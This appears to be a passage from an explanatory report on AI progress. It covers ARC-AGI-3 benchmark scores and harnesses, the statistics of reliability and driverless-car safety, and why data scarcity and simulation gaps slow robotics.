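| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra barely needed extra reasoning effort. Without it, even the maximum effort left it far behind.

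Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the setup for the higher figure. However, similar settings did much less for an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which then scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra needed both the better memory and its own greater ability to reach 99.9%. (Sol's 7.8% and 38.3% probably come from different sets of games, since OpenAI claims only a tripling.)

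Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for ARC or containing knowledge of its format. Scores from an ARC-specific harness can be very misleading. In one game, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. With Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median left out testers who failed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. But Astra was much more expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while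 testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Later results and doubts about how far the skill extends

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. ARC Prize also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% that month. ARC Prize does not say which harness produced these results, so they cannot be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

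TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but scored 53 on an index of coding tasks, the same as GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that users complained of the model repeating steps in long jobs.

Some evidence also suggests that practice on similar games raised the scores. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent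 with training on games of the same type, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work.

### Why ARC stalled

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow mostly because AI systems lacked a way to adapt to a task during the test, which Chollet had designed ARC to require. Four years of larger language models raised the score from 0% to 5%, while o3 and test-time training, which both allow this adaptation, raised it by tens of points within months. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that even the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they could not reason or adapt in this way.

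Lack of effort probably added to the delay. In 2024, the prize fund was more than 50 times as large as in 2020, and the best private score rose by about 20 percentage points. But a larger prize might not have raised scores much in 2020, because the 2024 winners built on pretrained language models that did not yet exist. OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to the prize to develop long reasoning, such as its use in mathematics and programming.

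ARC's design made AI look weaker than a random set of puzzles would. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the goal for every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and ARC's makers dropped games that too few people could solve. Someone could just as easily collect puzzles that favour computers. ARC's design helps explain why AI scored very low on each new version at first, but not why the first version lasted so long. AI mastered ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 far sooner, even though the foundation designed them to challenge much stronger systems.

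Developers didn't need to build hardware or obtain permits once a method worked, so years of low scores were a poor guide to the months that followed. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could win. Astra's results disproved this about six months after the games came out.

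## Why the last fraction of reliability takes years

On dangerous or very long tasks, a system that works 99% of the time may still be many years from replacing people. A driving error can kill someone, whereas an error on an ARC puzzle only loses a point. Engineers measure reliability in nines. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as from 99% to 99.9% success. Later nines take longer to measure than early ones and can need far more data.

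### Small errors over many steps

If a system completes each step of a task correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0% |
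| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A task ten times as long needs about one more nine of reliability per step, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, for the same overall chance of success. Noticing and repairing mistakes works just as well as avoiding them. A system that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of them will finish a 100-step task correctly about 90% of the time.

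### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

A system with no failures so far may simply have been lucky. If its true failure rate is *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> when *r* is small. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

*e*<sup>−*rn*</sup> = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

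The same rule works for any repeated task, and it gives the 1.5% limit for the 200 boxes that Generalist's robot folded in a row.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time of the report, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

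That is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars were 20% safer than people would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if they were only 5% safer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles.

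*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, reached their multi-billion-mile estimates with a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes calculating upper limits for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. An exact calculation for rare, unrelated events gives these distances for RAND's human death rate:

| Fatal events so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
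|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Cars that are much safer than people therefore don't need billions of miles to show it. A fleet that was 80% safer would have an 87% chance of at most two fatal events in 578 million miles. The 11 billion mile figure applies to cars that are only slightly safer than people.

### What Waymo's record shows about deaths

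By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, almost exactly RAND's minimum, but people had died in crashes involving them. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider.

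Waymo reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death over the whole distance driven, so at most about three were fatal, unless the count omits other fatal crashes because Waymo could not obtain a police report.

Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% upper limit of 2.3. The true rate could be well below the national human figure or twice that figure. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, so it was driving about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would pass 578 million miles around the end of 2027, and each further fatal crash would add more than 100 million miles to the distance required.

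The benchmark is also approximate. RAND's rate covers all US roads, including freeways, and all vehicles, including motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, argues that researchers should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which would raise the 275 million miles to 291 million.

Death counts also include crashes that no driver could have prevented. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). As in the two earlier cases, the Waymo does not seem to have started the chain of events.

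Other evidence suggests that Waymo's cars do prevent deaths. Their rate of serious crashes is very low, and Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

A safety researcher argues in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that road miles should add to the confidence engineers already have from earlier work. Suppose that before launch they are 90% sure that a car has one-fifth of the human death rate, and otherwise expect it to have twice the human rate. If that 90% is justified, then after 100 million miles without a death they should be 98.5% sure that the car is the safer kind. The 3/*n* rule alone would give an upper limit of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

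### Why each nine can need far more data

Measuring a rare failure is slow, and so is finding it in order to fix it. Suppose a car fails whenever it meets a new kind of situation, such as an unfamiliar arrangement of cones, but learns each kind after one encounter. Imagine three groups of situations:

| Group | Number of kinds | Miles between encounters with one particular kind | Miles between encounters with any kind in the group |
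|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Very rare | 100,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 |

At first, the car fails about once every 90 miles. After it learns all the uncommon kinds, it fails about once every 900 miles, and after it learns the rare ones too, about once every 10,000. Each stage adds roughly one nine of reliability, but the car needs several thousand miles to encounter all the uncommon kinds, several million to encounter the rare ones and several billion to encounter the very rare ones, so each nine takes about 1,000 times as much driving as the one before.

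This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare events make up a large share of the total. More generally, suppose the *k*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*<sup>*α*</sup>, where *α* is greater than 1. After *n* miles the car has met most kinds with a frequency above 1/*n*, which is about *n*<sup>1/*α*</sup> kinds. Adding up the frequencies of the remaining kinds gives

failure rate ∝ *n*<sup>−(*α*−1)/*α*</sup>

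If *α* is 2, a tenfold cut in failures takes 100 times as much data. If *α* is 1.5, as in the table, it takes 1,000 times as much. When the tail is very thin (a large *α*), it takes little more than ten times as much.

Nobody has measured *α* for driving well enough to tell which figure applies. Real systems can do better than this imaginary car, because a lesson about one kind of situation may help with others, and developers can simulate rare situations instead of waiting for them on the road. They can also do worse, because one encounter with a situation is often not enough to learn to handle it, as Waymo's repeated trouble with roadworks shows.

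### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why the technology had taken so long. Karpathy recalled that after a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, he thought a finished product was very close. He now calls the progress from demonstration to product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

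This is an experienced engineer's impression, and he was unsure of the number. It can be true even if each nine needs far more data, because a larger fleet and better tools let the same team collect and use more data. Waymo's driverless mileage grew from 65,000 in September 2020 to 271.3 million in June 2026, a factor of about 4,000. In the imaginary example, that increase would be enough for just over one more nine.

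Karpathy thinks important software, unlike casual programming, must be at least as reliable as driving, since one error could expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel pointed out that human drivers, by his figures, make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and that a coding program would be much harder to release if it had to go that long without one.

Patel also suggested that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. A model that understands why someone is waving traffic away would not need training on that exact scene. If he is right, the same general understanding would cover many rare cases, and the later nines would need much less data. Karpathy accepted that today's models generalise better but thought they still had many gaps.

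### METR's estimate for Tesla

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* provides a measurement to compare with Karpathy's impression. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In 2025 METR estimated this for several kinds of work, including driving with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which a person has to supervise. If FSD drove for an hour without the person taking over (a disengagement), METR counted that as success at an hour-long task.

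The data came from FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two phone apps. METR left out software versions with few recorded miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight. It converted distance to time by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of driving for time *t* without a disengagement is *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>, where *m* is the average time between disengagements. That chance is one-half when *t* = *m* ln 2, so METR multiplied each average by ln 2, about 0.69.

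Tesla's horizon grew by about 0.6 doublings a year. A tenfold increase is log₂ 10, or 3.32 doublings, so at this pace one nine takes about 5.5 years. Other kinds of work improved much faster:

| Type of work | Time to double the horizon | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | About 3 months | About 10 months |
| METR's software and research tasks since 2024 | About 4 months | About 13 months |
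| Driving with Tesla's FSD | About 20 months | About 5.5 years |

The Tesla trend supports Karpathy's idea of steady progress, because under exponential growth each nine takes the same amount of time. But the pace is slower than he remembers. Five years at 0.6 doublings a year is an eightfold improvement, slightly less than the tenfold improvement needed for one nine.

METR warns that people may use FSD mainly where they expect it to work, and that Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. Drivers may also take over when they don't need to. The comparison with other fields isn't quite fair either, because all of METR's other data come from benchmarks, which are usually easier than real work. Some of the gap between software and driving may therefore reflect the difference between tests and real-world use.

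A model can have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable on short tasks. If failures occur at a constant rate, a model with a 100-minute horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half. The curve that METR fitted to its software tasks is less steep and would give about 30 seconds. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data.

Newer figures do not extend METR's trend directly. Tesla's reports on its driverless service cover crashes, not disengagements. For Waymo, the newsletter Understanding AI reported 34 airbag crashes in 96 million miles to June 2025. Over the next year and 175 million miles, the total rose by about 46, to about 80. If Waymo counted both periods the same way, its crash rate fell by roughly a quarter, but chance could explain a difference of this size.

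Crash rates may also have little room left to fall. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's software could improve a great deal without preventing most of these.

### How often different tasks can go wrong

The number of nines a task needs depends on what a failure costs. In the table below, the warehouse rate is only an illustration, and the last column applies the same reasoning as RAND's minimum to each task:

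| Setting | Failure | Tolerated rate | Perfect record needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | Losing to the champion | Just under 1 in 2 | 5 games |
| Warehouse | Dropping or misplacing an item | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 items |
| Breast screening | A cancer diagnosed between screenings | 1 in 570 women | 1,700 women |
| Road | A death | 1 in 92 million miles | 275 million miles |

A game program can lose often and still be the best player in the world. Deep Blue lost one of its six games against Kasparov in 1997 and won the match.

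In a warehouse, the acceptable failure rate depends on how much work it takes to fix each failure. Suppose ten robots each handle 400 items an hour, the human speed in Amazon's comparison, and each failure takes a worker one minute to fix. At a 99% success rate, the level Generalist claims for GEN-1's best jobs, the worker spends 40 minutes of every hour fixing failures. At 99.9%, that falls to 4 minutes, which cuts the labor cost of failures by 90%.

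The screening rate comes from the Swedish trial, where standard double reading found only 73.8% of cancers. Clinics accept this partly because women return for another screening and can see a doctor about symptoms in between. Researchers can test a new system on a few thousand women, but must wait up to two years to learn which cancers it missed.

Driving requires far more reliability than handling items. A robot that works at human speed and mishandles one item in 1,000 fails every two and a half hours. A car that matched the human death rate would drive for about 3.7 million hours per death at 25 mph, roughly a million times as long.

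### Human drivers also fail

Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people on US roads every year, but 99.9999989% of miles pass without a death. A driverless car therefore has to be nearly perfect just to match them, with about eight nines of reliability per mile. Much of the long wait for driverless cars came from how rarely people make fatal mistakes.

The objection is stronger against demands for proof, because if a car is already somewhat safer than human drivers, every year of delay leads to avoidable deaths. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for comparing small risks at launch with larger gains later. Waymo supports early deployment by citing RAND's finding that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

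That argument holds only if the cars are safer than human drivers at launch, or if launching them soon makes them so. Nobody can show that they cause fewer deaths until a large fleet is on the road. Regulators could reasonably accept less than proof that the cars are safer. Kalra and Paddock mention testing whether they are at most slightly worse than people, which could take fewer miles if the cars are in fact better. They also recommend pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence arrives. The human benchmark will probably change too, since US deaths per mile fell by 37% between 1994 and 2013, largely because vehicles became safer.

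### Stopping or calling a person

A system may not need to be extremely reliable on its own if it can stop or ask for help. If a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 miles, and its fallback works 99.9% of the time, it gets into danger only once every million miles. A warehouse robot can usually wait safely for a worker, and screening software can pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist, so both can be useful years before they match people on the whole task.

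The calculation works only if the system detects that it is in trouble. When Waymo's cars drove between cones into roadworks, the software had failed to detect that the scene required caution. Fallbacks can also fail together, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. Karpathy argues that robotaxi companies have partly moved the human driver out of sight, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo has one remote worker for every 43 cars, so it has removed most of the labour but still depends on people for some of its reliability.

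Stopping can cause a crash. Understanding AI found that in nearly all the serious crashes Waymo's cars may have contributed to, the cars had been too cautious. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US Route 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

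The right response after a collision can depend on details the car has to understand. Cruise's car injured a pedestrian further by moving when it should have stayed still. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. A rule of always stopping after a collision would have prevented the pedestrian's further injury but would also have left the Waymo on the teenager's foot.

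Fallbacks therefore do the most to reduce how reliable the software must be where stopping is harmless and help can arrive in time. On a freeway, a stopped car is a hazard and a remote worker may be too slow to help, so the software has to handle nearly everything itself.

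## Scarce data, missing simulators and the physical world

Learning to handle rare situations takes a lot of practice, which a computer can generate itself in some domains. A Go program can play millions of games against itself within days. A robot hand can't practise this way, because no simulator reproduces friction and contact accurately enough, and there was no large record of hand movements to learn from instead. Scarce data explains much of the delay in robotics but less of the delay in driving, where Tesla recorded far more miles than Waymo yet started a driverless service years later.

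### How Go programs make their own data

In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. AlphaZero then used the same method for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. Training repeats five steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations and gives each legal move a probability.
2. At the end of the game, the software applies the rules to determine the winner.
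3. For each position, the program stores the search's move probabilities *π* and the final result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. A neural network learns to predict both from the position alone.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

If the network predicts a result *v* and gives move *a* the probability *p*<sub>*a*</sub>, training mainly reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub>, summed over the legal moves *a*

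The first part is small when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second is small when its output matches the search's. The search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, and the network can improve by copying them.

AlphaGo Zero still needs a huge amount of data, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, but it can generate that data because it has the exact rules of Go. It plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), this gives the program a natural curriculum from easy examples to hard ones.

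AlphaZero evaluated 16,000 Go positions a second, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). At that speed, it could evaluate 800,000 positions in 50 seconds, while Google's robot arms took two months to make 800,000 grasps. A robot may learn more from one grasp than AlphaZero did from one position, but generating more positions requires only more computing time.

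*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes self-play as a way to substitute computing power for data. Self-play works only where a contest between two players produces the experience the system needs. Two simulated robots could not learn how a wet cup slips by competing with each other unless the simulator already modeled friction correctly.

### What other domains lack

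Go has exact rules, games that cost almost nothing and a winner that software can identify. Few other tasks have all three.

A system trained in an inexact simulator learns the simulator's mistakes along with the skill. Training also needs an automatic score to identify which attempts the system should copy. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives the example of law, where AI could write millions of arguments but would get no immediate, accurate feedback on which were good. Robots have a similar problem because, as Generalist points out, the definition of success depends on the task and the customer.

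Language models got around the lack of a simulator by learning from text that people had already written. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) reports that GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the largest models now use tens of trillions. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text existed.

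Nobody had to operate a machine to recreate those sentences, but *Teach and Grow* (2026) explains that much of the data robots need, such as matched records of images, movements, contacts and failures, does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator.

The slow cases compare with Go like this:

| Task | Simulator | Automatic score | Existing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Exact | Yes | Many human games, which AlphaZero didn't need |
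| ARC puzzles | Exact for puzzles that developers invent | Yes | A few hundred public tasks |
| Reading scans | Approximate | No, it takes experts or later diagnoses | Hospital archives, often with unreliable labels |
| Driving | Approximate | For collisions, but not for good judgement | Little until companies sent out cars with sensors |
| Handling objects | Poor for contact | For some tasks | Very little that includes robot commands |

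### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

To show the scale of the shortage, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model.

Common conversion factors give a similar figure. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute, or 23,400 tokens an hour. For 20 trillion tokens, that gives

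20 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 23,400 ≈ 855 million hours ≈ 97,500 years of reading without a break

The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in slightly less than a year. At that pace, it would take about 100,000 years for robots to have as much data as language models.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- An hour of robot data is worth as much as an hour of reading.
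- Robots need as much data as language models.
- Only video paired with a robot's motor commands counts.
- The pace of collection never increases.

In *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (The Robot Report, 2025), Goldberg said that robots would probably need much more data than language models because their task is more complex. The fourth assumption is the weakest, and he proposes ways to collect data faster.

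### How the gap changes with the datasets of 2026

Collections of robot data have grown slowly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists 20,000 hours for LingBot-VLA, twice as much as for π0 in 2024. Recordings of people have grown much faster. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, used 100,000 hours of people working with hand-held devices, plus 7,200 hours from real robots. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) describes a million-hour collection, a tenth of which NVIDIA has released.

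The table converts these amounts to years of continuous recording and gives the multiple needed to reach 100,000 years:

| Collection | Hours | Years | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's essay | About 9,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| LingBot-VLA, robot recordings | 20,000 | 2.3 | 44,000 |
| Xiaomi, hand-held devices | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| Generalist, mostly wearable devices | 500,000 | 57 | 1,800 |
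| Dyna Robotics, first-person video | 1 million | 114 | 880 |

Dyna Robotics (2026) gives its total as 170 years because it counts only waking hours. All the figures from 2026 are the developers' own.

If human recordings count, the gap has shrunk from 100,000-fold to less than 900-fold. Collection has also sped up. In May 2025, the largest collection of skilled hand movements was 829 hours, recorded by Hoque and colleagues. Dyna announced its million hours 15 months later, although its video lacks the finger positions that Hoque and colleagues recorded. If the largest collection grew tenfold each year, it would reach 100,000 years of recordings, or 876 million hours, in about three years. At an illustrative wage of $10 an hour, paying people to record the rest would cost about $8.8 billion.

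Goldberg doubts that video can replace robot data. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but thinks it is extremely hard to recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images. Newer collections partly avoid this problem by tracking the hands during recording.

One direct comparison supports using human video to train robots. *HumanScale* (2026) pretrained models on 100 to 5,000 hours of human video, then trained them on robot data. Their error in predicting robot movements fell steadily with more video, for both familiar and new tasks. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) summarises a further finding that human video can work better than the same number of hours of robot data. But the comparison measured prediction error, and even a small error can make a robot drop something if it happens at the wrong moment.

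The number of hours is also a poor measure of variety. Ambi's sorting robots collected 22 years of data in four years, far more than the largest dataset in Goldberg's calculation. But the data came from sorting packages, so a robot could learn little from it about folding clothes.

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* is more optimistic. It starts from the 2 trillion tokens used to train the language model Llama 2 and assumes a robot collects 10 useful tokens a second. One robot would need about 6,300 years, which the essay raises to 70,000 because robots don't do useful work all the time. It then divides by 1,000 for a fleet of robots, by 10 for simulated data and by 10 again for human video, which gives about eight months.

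The last two divisions overstate the saving. If each year of robot data comes with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video, the total is 21 years of data rather than 100. The project would then take more than three years, but still far fewer than 100,000.

Neither calculation shows how much data robots need. GEN-1 reached 99% success on three repetitive jobs, according to Generalist, with less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years of data. People learn to handle objects during childhood. Goldberg's figure measures how much data language models used, and better learning methods could make much of that data unnecessary for robots.

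### Why simulated practice fails with real objects

Simulation could supply unlimited robot data if it were accurate. Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but poorly for manipulation. A hand may touch an object in many places at once, and one bad contact can end the attempt, whereas a walking robot touches the ground in a few places and can correct a slightly bad step with the next one.

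The sim-to-real gap has several causes:

- Friction: the force between two surfaces depends on moisture, dust and microscopic roughness, which are hard to measure.
- Contact: forces change abruptly when surfaces meet, so a tiny error can make a robot drop a glass of water.
- Deformable objects: a towel can fold in countless ways, so a simulator has to approximate it with a limited number of connected points.
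- Sensor noise: glare, blur and stray reflections make real measurements messier than simulated ones.
- Other people: a recorded driver doesn't react if the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, and a modelled driver may react differently from a real person.

Robots do worse in tests as a task involves more contact. Dex-Net's simple gripper succeeded on 93% of real grasps of known objects, while OpenAI's five-fingered hand completed only about a quarter as many block rotations in reality as in simulation.

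### Better physics and fitting to measurements

Developers can make a simulator more accurate by adding detail, such as soft fingertips or cloth modeled with more points. This takes more computing power, and the simulation will still be inaccurate if the friction value is wrong.

They can also fit the simulator to measurements. Suppose a block slides at speed *v* and stops after a distance *d*. If friction alone stops it, the coefficient of friction is

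*μ* = *v*²/(2*gd*)

where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. A block that starts at 1 metre per second and stops after 17 centimetres gives a *μ* of about 0.30, which the developer can enter in the simulator. For a whole robot, software adjusts many such values at once until the simulated movements match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

A value fitted to measurements of one table may be wrong for the next table, or for the same table after a spill. Domain randomisation helps with this by training the robot on a range of values, but no value can fully make up for an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as the tendons missing from OpenAI's simulated hand.

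Developers can also mix simulated and real data. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* cites an NVIDIA project that combined 10 real demonstrations of each task with 1,000 simulated ones. The real examples can correct some of the simulator's errors, and the simulated ones add variety.

### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given what has happened so far and what the robot or car does. Developers feed each prediction back into the network to get a simulation that responds to actions. The network learns from recordings how things move, so developers don't have to write equations for cloth or friction.

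World models have a data shortage too. To learn the effects of actions, they need recordings that show which action led to which change. *From Tokens to States* (2026) estimates that there are about 10<sup>9</sup> such samples, compared with 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of text. *DreamDojo* presents a world model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video. Most of that video had no action labels, so the model learned its own codes for the movements.

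A world model's errors can also build up, because each prediction starts from the one before. A generated video may look convincing even if a cup in it slides as no real cup would, and a robot trained on the video would learn the wrong grip. Driving suits world models better, because a car mainly has to see other objects and avoid touching them.

Waymo (2026) announced its own version, the Waymo World Model, in February. It builds on Genie 3, a model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar measurements as well as camera images. Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

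- Driving actions: they can replay a recorded trip but have the car take a different route, or drive on where it had yielded.
- Scene layout: they can change the lanes and traffic lights, or the positions and behaviour of other road users.
- Written instructions: they can change the weather or time of day, or request a scene such as an elephant in the road.

Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because they have no images from its new position. Waymo's model generates those images. It can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation that includes lidar data, so engineers can use scenes from places where Waymo has never driven.

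Waymo has published no measurements of how well its cars' behaviour in the new simulator matches their behaviour on the road. Accuracy is also hardest to check for rare events, where the simulator is most useful. If no Waymo has ever recorded an elephant, for example, engineers have no real lidar measurements to compare with the generated ones.

Waymo's examples in the announcement included a flooded street with furniture floating in it. Three months later, the company paused service in two states after its cars drove into flooded streets, and its trouble with freeway roadworks continued into November. Being able to generate a rare scene did not ensure that the cars could handle it. These failures don't prove that the simulator was inaccurate, though, because Waymo has not said how much it had trained or tested its software on simulated floods and roadworks.

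### Slow trials, breakage, hardware and touch

A physical machine creates four separate problems for AI, and more data solves only some of them.

Physical trials are slow because a robot can't practise faster than real time. As Goldberg told The Robot Report, eight hours of remote operation gives eight hours of data. OpenAI's simulations produced practice for its block-turning hand about 17,500 times as fast as one physical hand could. Its Rubik's cube network trained on 13,000 years of simulated practice, which would have taken 1,000 physical hands 13 years. Using more robots saves time but costs more.

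A Go program can lose a million games without damage. A robot hand may need repairs after a bad grip, and a self-driving car may injure someone, so developers have to limit the failures from which these machines could learn. Repairs and modifications can also make earlier training less useful, as OpenAI found when it retested its block-turning network on modified equipment.

Training can't overcome the limits of a robot's hardware. If a gripper's motors are too weak to open a jar, more data won't help. Developers can test for this by having a skilled person operate the robot remotely. If the operator can do the task, the hardware is good enough and the software needs to improve. If the operator fails, the cause is less clear, since the controls may be slow or the view poor. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a clear account of which problems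 scaling can reduce and which need engineering work on the particular robot.

A robot may have no touch sensors, or it may have them but no touch recordings to learn from. More ordinary video would not supply those recordings, so Brooks's objection would still matter even if the 100,000-year gap closed.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

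Hans Moravec thought evolution explained why seeing and moving seem easy to people while reasoning seems hard. Animals have been evolving ways to sense the world and move through it for up to a billion years, so people do both very well. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it.

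Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's evolutionary age does not fully explain why it is hard for computers. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. In his view, age matters only if natural selection also strongly rewarded improvement at the skill.

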